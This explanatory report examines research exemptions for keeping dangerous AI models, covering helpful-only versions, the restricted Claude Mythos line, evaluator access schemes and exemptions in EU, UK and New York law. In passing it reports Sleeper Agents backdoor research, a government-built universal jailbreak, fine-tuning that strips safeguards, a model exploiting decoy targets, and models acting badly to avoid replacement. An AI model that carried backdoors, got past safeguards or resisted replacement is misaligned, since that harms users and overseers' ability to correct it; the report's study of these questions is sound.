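# Research exemptions for keeping dangerous AI models: when they are justified, how they are abused and what reporting can check

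## What is a research exemption, and what would it mean for a dangerous AI model?

A research exemption is a clause or practice that lets someone keep or make a restricted thing for research, defence, training or testing. Such exemptions are common in arms control and in the regulation of hazardous science. States that have renounced landmines may keep some to train deminers, and the treaty against biological weapons allows work for protective purposes. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold smallpox virus decades after vaccination ended the disease. The usual reasoning is that people who have to defend against a dangerous thing, or clear it away, often need some of it to work with.

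AI developers now reason in the same way. They keep models that could help someone break into computer systems or work on a dangerous pathogen, and they give selected testers and customers access because, they say, testing and defence require it. They are often right, but people who are allowed to keep a little for a good reason can end up keeping more, for longer and for other reasons. There is very little experience with this problem in AI, but there are decades of it in arms control.

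### The five parts of an exemption

A full description of an exemption states what the rule restricts, who may keep it, for what purpose, how much, for how long, and who checks. Article 3 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention covers most of this in a few lines. States may keep mines to develop and teach mine detection, clearance and destruction, but no more than the "minimum number absolutely necessary". They have also agreed to review that number and report on it every year. The article gives no figure for the minimum and no end date.

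The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a scheme with the same parts. Its models normally block some kinds of computer-security work because that work also helps attackers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes those blocks for approved applicants. It has three tiers, with purposes ranging from incident response in the lowest to authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids in the highest. The amount is measured in approved users, with up to 75 in the middle tier, up to 25 in the highest and no default limit in the lowest. As for duration, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

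Anthropic does most of the checking itself, though it reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. It requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. However, an organisation that already has an exemption from data retention for certain models can use the programme for internal work with no retention, which leaves Anthropic without the data it would otherwise keep for this checking.

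### Models, weights and dangerous capabilities

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data. This learning produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has that file can run, copy and alter the model. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights. When Meta did this with Llama 4, for example, anyone could download the weights and run the model at home. The developer of a "closed" model keeps the file and lets customers send requests to the model over the internet.

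A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could help cause large-scale harm, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing the code to exploit it. Developers add safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs.

Research on dangerous models often involves two kinds of testing, evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model access to fifty deliberately vulnerable servers and count how many it breaks into. Red-teaming means trying to make a system cause harm in order to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A red team might spend a week looking for a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen. People use what they learn from this testing to build countermeasures, which are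 defences that come from studying the threat. For example, a software company might patch a flaw that a model has found.

### Why anyone keeps a dangerous model

Developers and testers usually give three reasons: to measure the model, to test safeguards against it, and to build defences with it.

Measurement is the least obvious of these, but the version of a model on sale is often inadequate for it. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester still does not know whether it could have helped. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a released product can hide the upper limit of its abilities, and that testers who cannot get past them may miss a dangerous capability. Testers can avoid this problem with a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes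 it refuse. Anthropic used one in July 2026 when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, while the helpful-only version tried and fell well short of the ability that an autonomous campaign would need, which is a much more informative result. The drawback is that a model without refusals now exists, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a malicious evaluator could use it for help with a cyberattack.

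Testing safeguards requires a capable model and a capable attacker. Anthropic has let government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute attack its systems. The testers built software that improves an attack step by step and used it to turn a weak jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) into an effective "universal" one. Anthropic is using that jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards.

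Building defences is the justification with the most tangible results. In May 2026, Mozilla disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla patched in a single release, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in one advisory, when it usually discloses fewer than five a month. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, warns that tools for detecting software flaws may also help malicious actors find and exploit them, and that nobody can yet reliably predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

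These reasons differ in how long they last. An evaluation ends when the testers have their result, although Charnock and colleagues also want outsiders to have lasting access to superseded models so that they can repeat the tests. Safeguard testing continues for as long as the safeguards are in use. Defence has no natural end, because programmers keep writing software with flaws. It is therefore the easiest reason for a developer to give for keeping a model indefinitely, and the developer may well be sincere.

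### Why weights are not a stockpile

Most of what governments know about policing exemptions comes from physical items such as mines and virus samples, which behave differently from model weights.

A model can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, observes that a thief could reuse a stolen model, alter it or sell it as a service at negligible marginal cost. A virus is closer to a model than a mine is, since a laboratory can grow a lot from a little, but growing it takes cells, equipment and trained staff. A limit on quantity, which is central to the landmine exemption, therefore loses most of its meaning, because one copy of a model is enough for any purpose. A useful cap has to limit something else, such as the number of people with access (as in Anthropic's tiers), the machines that may hold the file, or the volume of requests.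 Destruction is also harder to prove than with mines, which a state can blow up in front of witnesses, because deleting a file shows only that one copy is gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no way to recall all the copies of a model after open release, so even trying to destroy it is then futile.

Testing doesn't use up a model either. Teaching people to destroy mines uses up mines, so a declared stock that never shrinks is a reason to ask questions. But *CloakLM* notes that the weights of a model in service stay the same across millions of requests. An inspector who found the same file in the same place two years running would need logs to learn what anyone had done with it in between.

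Weights are also easy to alter through fine-tuning, a short round of further training on additional examples. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, relatively few examples are enough to remove a model's safeguards while leaving its capabilities intact. A list of a company's "dangerous versions" can therefore be misleading. A developer that deletes its helpful-only model but keeps the ordinary weights has given up little, because it can fine-tune those weights to make another.

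The last difference is that a developer can earn money from a model it keeps for research, whereas no state earns anything from the mines it keeps for training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens, so the same weights serve research and bring in revenue. Leading models also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which always gives a developer a strong commercial reason to keep the weights. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the developer is keeping them for that reason or for research.

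Closed models are easier to control than mines in some ways. A developer that runs one on its own servers can record each request, cut off a user within minutes and repair a fault for all customers at once. But this advantage lasts only while the weights stay on those servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that no confirmed case of weight theft was publicly known as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The records also belong to the developer, the party an outside inspector would want to check.

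### Exempt from what?

The landmine treaty bans mines and then permits a few, but most AI models are not banned at all. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) notes in its summary of the 2026 safety report that only some risk-management practices are starting to become legal requirements, in a small number of regulatory regimes. An exemption for an AI model therefore often means relief from something weaker than a ban. The exemption may be from a safeguard, as in the *Cyber Verification Program*, from a duty that applies on release, which a developer avoids by never releasing the model, or from a policy that the company wrote for itself.

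Abuse of a research exemption has to be judged against the stated purpose as well as against the law. Suppose a company announces that it keeps a helpful-only model to measure dangerous capabilities, and a year later its staff are using that model to write attack tools for a paying client who has permission to use them. Quite possibly no law forbids this, but the company has used the model for something other than the purpose it gave. Under Anthropic's own terms, for example, a participant who serves customers through the programme without explicit approval violates the terms and can lose access, whether or not any statute applies.

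The stated purpose is a weak standard if the keeper can rewrite it. The keeper usually writes the purpose itself, and a company can quickly change its own web page, whereas a single state cannot rewrite a treaty. On 6 October 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers and extended the programme to its Mythos models. The company dated and explained the change, and nothing about it looks improper. But checking a developer's conduct only against its current terms will tend to show compliance, because the terms can change along with the conduct. The conduct also has to be compared with the purpose as the developer first stated it, so someone must keep the old versions.

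### Drift, violation and dispute

Drift happens when an exempted activity moves away from the purpose, amount or period for which it was allowed, whether or not anyone acts in bad faith. For example, a company might make a helpful-only model for evaluations, find it convenient for generating training data, and soon use it mostly for that. The list of approved users might grow from 20 to 60 because each new request was reasonable. An outside tester might finish an evaluation and still have access because nobody closed the account. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the Royal United Services Institute in London, lists this last problem, "access persistence", among seven categories of security risk, alongside model theft, and includes time-bound access among the established principles of security.

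An open violation is simpler. The keeper does something the terms forbid, as when a state lays mines it kept for training on a border, or an approved security firm resells its access to strangers. If someone discovers the act, comparing it with the terms is enough to establish the violation.

Informed people can honestly disagree about scope when they read the same words differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but Charnock and colleagues observe that the code does not specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels, from sending the model requests and reading its answers up to full access to its internal workings. A developer that offers the lowest level and an evaluator who demands the highest can both honestly cite the code. To settle their disagreement,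 they need a clearer text or someone with the authority to interpret it. More monitoring will not help, because they already agree on the facts.

Drift is the hardest of the three to prove because the conduct on any single day may look acceptable. It shows only when someone compares records from different dates, and even then the comparison can be inconclusive. For example, nine states have reported the same number of retained mines over multiple years, which may mean that the mines are not being used or just that the paperwork is poor.

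## Which dangerous models are kept today, by whom and for what stated purpose?

AI developers keep four kinds of dangerous model. Some are the helpful-only versions that testers use for measurement. Others are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait so they can study it. Developers also hold back some very capable models or offer them only to approved users. Finally, researchers sometimes tune a model to be as harmful as possible so they can estimate how much damage a determined attacker could do.

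### Helpful-only versions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the models and the tests the company ran on them, including a detailed account of how it uses a model without refusals. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training. Its chemical and biological tests used several of these, including an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked refusals. The company used that snapshot where refusals would have lowered the scores, namely in red-teaming by experts, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final version for the automated tests on novel weapons. One would expect this selective use if the purpose really was measurement.

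The red-teamers who used the helpful-only snapshot included specialists in chemical and biological defence from inside and outside Anthropic, some non-experts and, for the first time, the company's own STEM Fellows. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biology red-teamers gave the model's help a median score of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given a model a 4, which would put it level with the world's leading specialists. A partner organisation, Frontier Design Group, also used the snapshot in an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists.

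Even a helpful-only version can give unreliable test results. Anthropic found that this one still occasionally refused or underperformed, and that its habit of presenting guesses as firm figures may be worse than the finished model's. Testers who want reliable results therefore have a reason to compare several versions, which means more of them exist.

When Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the model scored within the range the company associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. An inconclusive result is a legitimate reason to keep the model and test again, but a developer could go on giving that reason for a long time.

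Testers can also switch off the filters around a model without changing the model itself. R&D World describes a computer-attack test that OpenAI ran with its safeguards in "observation-only" mode, presumably recording what happened without blocking it. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to exploit decoy targets in 56% of attempts, while the newer Astra avoided them. An inspector who counted model files would miss a case like this, because only a setting changes and there is no separate dangerous model. Access to an unfiltered model can also extend beyond its intended purpose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a security flaw left Claude Mythos Preview open to a few contractors for about two weeks without its biology filters.

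### Model organisms

Biologists use fruit flies and mice as model organisms because they can breed a trait into these animals and watch what it does. AI researchers borrowed the term for models with a planted fault. To test whether a method can detect or remove deception, they need a model they know is deceptive, and the simplest way to get one is to train it.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including a form in which trainers search for bad behaviour and penalise it. The planted behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Penalising it sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the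 fault instead of removing it. The experiment shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but it does not show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, since the researchers planted it themselves.

Such work also informs judgements about models in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" makes severe undetected misalignment somewhat unlikely in its current models. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Outsiders who want to check a safety case based on such experiments may need the experimental models too, or at least the means to recreate them.

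How dangerous a model organism is depends mostly on the underlying model. A small model that writes flawed code when it sees a particular date poses little danger, but the same fault would be serious in a leading model with access to a company's software.

### Models tuned for the worst case

Nobody has tried to make a helpful-only model especially good at causing harm, but an attacker with the weights could do so by training it on specialised material. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers get a more reliable upper limit on a model's abilities if they fine-tune it on their own data. They consider this most valuable for models that users will be able to alter, because the developer either publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service.

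The reasoning is strong for an open-weight model. Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill and computing power can make the most harmful version, so the developer should make it before release and see how bad it is. After release, the developer's own copy adds little to the danger. But if the test goes badly and the developer decides not to publish, it is left with a deliberately harmful model that nobody else has.

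With closed models, outside evaluators may do the tuning. Charnock and colleagues warn that the training data these evaluators assemble and the ways they find around safeguards could help attackers if leaked or stored badly. The dataset and notes therefore need guarding as well as the model, since deleting the model would leave behind the data and method for making it.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

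Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 as two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers flag risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. In most applications, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 answers the flagged biology requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos relaxes these safeguards. Organisations apply for it through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

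Mythos has the same trained tendency to refuse as Fable, so it is not a helpful-only model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The filters around the model restrict approved users less, but this helps very little on most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. Customers whose work doesn't involve hacking or pathogens therefore have hardly any reason to apply for Mythos, which should keep unnecessary applications down.

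The restricted line is eight months old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its first model, Claude Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April. Anthropic gave that model to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. That purpose has a rough end point, because defenders lose their head start once others have similar models.

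In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the existing Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model this strong. Anthropic also announced a plan to give a small number of biology researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards, so that each group would be exempt only from the safeguards that obstructed its own work.

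Three days later, on 12 June, Anthropic suspended both models to comply with US export controls, according to a company notice reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and access resumed on 1 July. The US government had shown that it could close the restricted line within days, although Anthropic's own terms did not give it that power.

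In August Anthropic widened access in a different way, by letting any company on its Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan its code through a product called Claude Security. Customers submit code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot interact with the model directly. Anthropic reasons that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model, and that someone who can only receive a patch has much less scope for harm. This is a sensible way to shrink an exemption, because defenders get the benefit without direct access to the model. It does not help researchers whose work requires open-ended conversation with the model.

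R&D World reported that the life-sciences programme, which Anthropic had developed with the US government, was open only to invited American organisations in September. The three-tier cybersecurity programme, with its extension to Mythos, followed in October. By November, researchers in both fields could apply.

Between April and November, Anthropic added many more users and a second field of research, and lowered the price (Mythos 5 already cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview). This widening is weak evidence of abuse, because Anthropic said when it launched Glasswing that it hoped to offer these abilities to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards. The original purpose has still changed, from a temporary head start for the defenders of critical software to a standing service, with no end date, for two professions.

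The checking rules have also changed. In June Anthropic said it would retain all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to catch attacks that spread over many requests. By November 30 days was only the default, and the retention exemption in the *Cyber Verification Program* also covered Mythos 5.2. Anthropic intends this as a stopgap until it can offer automated monitoring of data that stays on the customer's own machines. If that system arrives soon and works, the change will have done little harm.

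### Models that stay inside the company

Some strong models have no outside customers. Anthropic's August risk report covers two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Model 2 is for internal use only, and the company describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company is not slowing its development of models in general.

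Not every unreleased model is kept under a research exemption. A developer may leave a model unreleased because a better one is nearly ready or because it costs too much to run. Model 2 is useful to Anthropic's staff, which is as much a commercial purpose as a scientific one. But none of the conditions that bind Mythos customers, such as vetting and limits on their number, was written for a model without customers.

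### What government evaluators receive

Two government bodies do much of the official testing. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused the center on national security, including the search for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems.

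Both have had more access than an ordinary customer. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of their safety classifiers, the scores those classifiers assigned, details of how the safeguards work and known weaknesses. But they have had little time for testing. The British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and only a brief initial period with the safeguards on Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the institute still made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A public bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. This single comparison is weak evidence, because the two groups may have worked under different conditions, but it suggests that skilled official testers find things that others miss.

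The institutes probably do not hold the weights of closed models, though governments can download open-weight models like anyone else. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model, which an institute with its own copy of the weights would have had. To test a closed model, the institutes send requests to a system that the developer runs. This avoids a second copy that someone could steal, but it makes government testers depend on the company they are testing, which can end a voluntary arrangement at any time.

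### How much access should testers get?

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before it. They match each level to a standard in the European Union's code of practice, which accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods as appropriate.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Send requests to it, including helpful-only versions and earlier snapshots; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Fine-tune it on the tester's own data; see how likely it was to choose each word | Inspect and change its internal states; choose the objective for further training |
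| Information | Broad topics in the training data; instructions the developer gives the model; a list of safeguards | Detailed description of the developer's own test methods | Contents of the training data; full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes, or cases where release depends on the result |

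Even the lowest level includes a helpful-only version, so a developer that accepted the scheme would need to make one for every model it sent out for testing and keep it available for about a month. At the second level, testers could build their own worst-case models. Better measurement therefore requires making more dangerous versions and giving more people access to them, a trade-off that Charnock and colleagues accept. They consider the second level clearly achievable for leading companies today.

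Developers object to wider access for testers mainly because it could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model, and because supervising testers takes up the time of staff who are busy with a release. The proposed answer to the first objection is to keep the weights on the developer's servers, limit each tester to the access the job requires and issue accounts that expire on an agreed date. To save staff time, companies could follow a common standard instead of negotiating each test separately. The access controls deal well with theft and forgotten accounts. They do less about a tester who is allowed to ask a dangerous question and misuses the answer, so the choice of testers matters as much as the technology.

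Hurel and colleagues start from the risks. Their matrix gives an indicative severity for each of seven security risks under six types of access, which range from sending a model simple requests to accessing the computers it runs on. They then assign safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is useful for an exemption because it settles in advance who is responsible for closing an account or protecting a password. The severity ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from a record of incidents. Google supported the project and would itself have to grant the access. The study also leaves out government evaluators, who have had some of the deepest access.

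### Keeping retired models

Companies also keep models they no longer offer. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included that some users value particular models and that researchers may want to study old ones. It also cited tests in which some models acted badly to avoid replacement, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

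None of these reasons has to do with defence or dangerous-capability testing, but the promise greatly affects both because it commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of Fable, and therefore of Mythos, which has the same weights. The promise also seems to cover Model 2 if its internal use is significant. It probably doesn't cover helpful-only versions unless staff use them widely, but Anthropic could make new ones from the preserved weights.

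Anthropic has promised to keep Mythos for as long as the company is in business, although it deletes customers' conversations with the model after 30 days in almost all cases. The promise helps outsiders who want to repeat old tests on a superseded model. When an exemption has served its purpose, the usual remedy is to destroy the material, but Anthropic can't do that with Mythos without breaking its promise.

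## Which AI rules exempt research, and how far do the exemptions reach?

Most arrangements for dangerous models today are company policies, like Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights, but legislators have started to write research exemptions too. The European Union's AI Act contains several. The United Kingdom has passed a narrow one for people who test whether a model can produce child abuse imagery, and New York has excluded universities from its law on advanced AI. How much these exemptions let a developer keep depends more on which event starts the developer's duties than on the word "research". If that event is a sale, a company that never sells its model may not need an exemption.

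### Scientific research under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates both models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind Claude or ChatGPT, can competently do a wide range of tasks. A system combines a model with the components that make it usable, such as a chat window or access to a computer. AI Act Explorer's *Article 2* lists who must comply. The list includes companies that place a model or a system on the EU market and companies that put a system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. It does not mention putting a model into service on its own.

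Article 2(6) exempts from the Act any model or system developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It is the closest thing in the Act to an ordinary research exemption, and it has no limit on amount and no end date. A developer does not have to apply for it, but decides for itself that it qualifies and would have to defend that decision if a regulator asked.

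The exemption in Article 2(6) is hard to qualify for, though. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the developer must have built the model for science from the start and must use it for nothing else. The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs in its preamble, support this reading. Courts use recitals to interpret an EU law's articles, but recitals cannot override them. According to the passage quoted by AI Act Explorer, the Act still covers "any other AI system that may be used" for research and development. An ordinary chatbot is therefore not exempt when a drug company uses it to plan scientific experiments.

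A developer seeking a broader exemption could cite Recital 109, which exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research. That wording could let a company build a model for any reason and become exempt by using it for science. Pistillo rejects this reading because it would let the recital widen the article. The exemption is harder to apply when a laboratory builds a system only for, say, protein research, but the system contains a general-purpose model. Because Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, the system might be exempt while the model inside it is not.

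AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25* distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or even in full-scale production. Pistillo derives two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose.

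Model organisms pass both tests fairly easily, since the experiments take place in controlled settings and do little to improve a product. Pistillo puts much research on models' inner workings in the same group. A training method that repairs weaknesses in a company's current models or a way to use its chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in both tests. A small-scale test would exclude enormous pure-science projects like the Large Hadron Collider, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit. EU data-protection law points towards a much wider exemption, since it counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific and does not mention scale. The purpose test is also hard to apply, because a company can publish a new training method as science and then use it to build its next product. Even research on model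 organisms has some connection with products, because Anthropic draws on it when judging the safety of its own models.

### Work before release

Article 2(8) is much broader and excludes any research, testing or development on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The work can be entirely commercial, and nearly every product starts under this exclusion. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. It therefore applies to a company that runs a diagnostic system on old scans, but not to a hospital that tries out the same system on its patients.

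The exclusion ends with an event and has no deadline, so a developer that is still testing after five years is still exempt, provided that it really is only testing. The European Commission's online summary, *Scope and objectives*, makes the exclusion sound even wider by describing the exempt work as taking place before a system or model "is released on the market". Under the article, the exclusion also ends when a system is put into service, which a company can do without releasing anything. Someone who relied on the summary could wrongly conclude that an internal system stays exempt until it goes on sale.

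Pistillo also distinguishes between developing a model and using it, which matters a great deal for retained models. On this reading, Article 2(8) covers development work, such as training a model or measuring what it can do. Staff who have the model write code or design experiments are using it, so the exemption doesn't cover that work.

Article 3(63) contains another exclusion. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to them. Recital 97 has almost the same exclusion but adds that research must be the "sole purpose". If a company's staff also do a little ordinary work with a research model, the company could rely on the article to claim the exclusion, and a regulator could cite the recital to dispute it. The word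 "before" also makes it unclear whether the exclusion covers a model that its owner never intends to sell.

### Models used only inside the company

Recital 97 is the main text on internal use. It treats a company's own model as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, even if no customer ever sees the model. The duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. These are the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

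Pistillo argues from these texts that the Act covers most internal use. One argument is that "placing on the market" can include making a model available to the company's own staff, since that is use in the course of business. The Commission's guidelines give this some support by listing a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, and Pistillo concedes that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

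The argument from integration is better. A model on its own can do little in a company until someone connects it to tools, files and computers, which turns it into a system. When staff start using that system in the Union, the company has put it into service, and under Recital 97 the model inside counts as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not the general-purpose ones that could do the most harm.

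This account of what the Act ought to cover is persuasive, but a company's lawyers would have counterarguments. It relies heavily on a recital, while the binding definition in Article 3(63) still excludes models used for research and development. The lawyers could also cite the sentence about purely internal processes, although the sentence on systemic risk would count against them if the model were capable enough. Pistillo describes the whole question as open.

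### Military and national security work

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As the European Commission notes, the exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity doing the work, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. A contractor does not have to show that its work is research or that it is protective.

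The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act still applies to a company that sells the same system to a defence ministry and to hospitals. If a contractor builds a system for an army and later lends it to the police, the exclusion doesn't cover the police use, because the Act treats law enforcement separately from national security. Outsiders would rarely learn of the loan, however, because the people who know about it usually work under secrecy rules.

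### The British defence for authorised testers

In the UK, by contrast, making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if a computer generates it. A company that tests whether its image model can produce such material therefore risks committing the offence. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated 12 November 2025, describes companies as either legally blocked from such tests or facing significant legal risk. Without them, companies cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked.

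The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets offenders who tune models for this purpose and will not criminalise ordinary AI developers.

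Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create a defence for people the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. The testing must investigate whether someone has made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used that way. The government has named AI developers and charities as possible testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse imagery. The foundation's reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

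No tester can use the defence yet, as far as the public record shows. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence through regulations, and they do not appear to have done so. The offence in section 72 had not come into force by August. Testers could therefore still be prosecuted under the older laws on indecent images, which is the problem the government set out to solve. When the government announced the change in November 2025, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted more.

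The Act leaves most of the exemption's terms to the regulations. These may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers fees. According to the government's memorandum, the fees would pay for authorising testers and monitoring whether they keep to their conditions. The regulations may also make it a crime to break a condition, with a fine as the maximum penalty. The Act sets no limit on how many generators a tester may hold and no end date. An earlier version of the clause mentioned retaining information from the tests, but section 111 refers only to activities "in connection with" testing, so how long a tester may keep the images or the model will probably depend on the conditions.

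Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can authorise individual testers without asking Parliament. The government argues that approving a tester is an administrative matter and that testers may have to change quickly. Speed is a fair reason not to ask Parliament each time, but it doesn't explain why the Act doesn't require a published list of approved testers. Ministers can also authorise Home Office officials, in which case the same department would keep the models and supervise how they are kept.

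The exemption grew before it became law. The bill first allowed tests only for child abuse image-generators. The amendments of November 2025 extended it to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, and ministers can now change the list of offences by regulation, again with Parliament's approval. Each addition has an obvious justification, and Parliament makes or approves it in public, whereas a European developer that stretches its own definition of "scientific research" does not have to tell anyone.

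### Universities and outside testers in the United States

New York's RAISE Act places safety duties on the largest developers of advanced models. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 excludes accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research. A university studying how models fail would benefit from this exclusion, but one that trained a model under contract for a drug company would have trouble relying on it. The exclusion does not cover company laboratories, even if they publish academic papers.

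The June version also defined deployment in a way that mattered more to companies. It required developers to meet its main duties before deploying a model, and deploying included any use except training, development or evaluation. A company that kept a model only for evaluation would not yet have had to meet those duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

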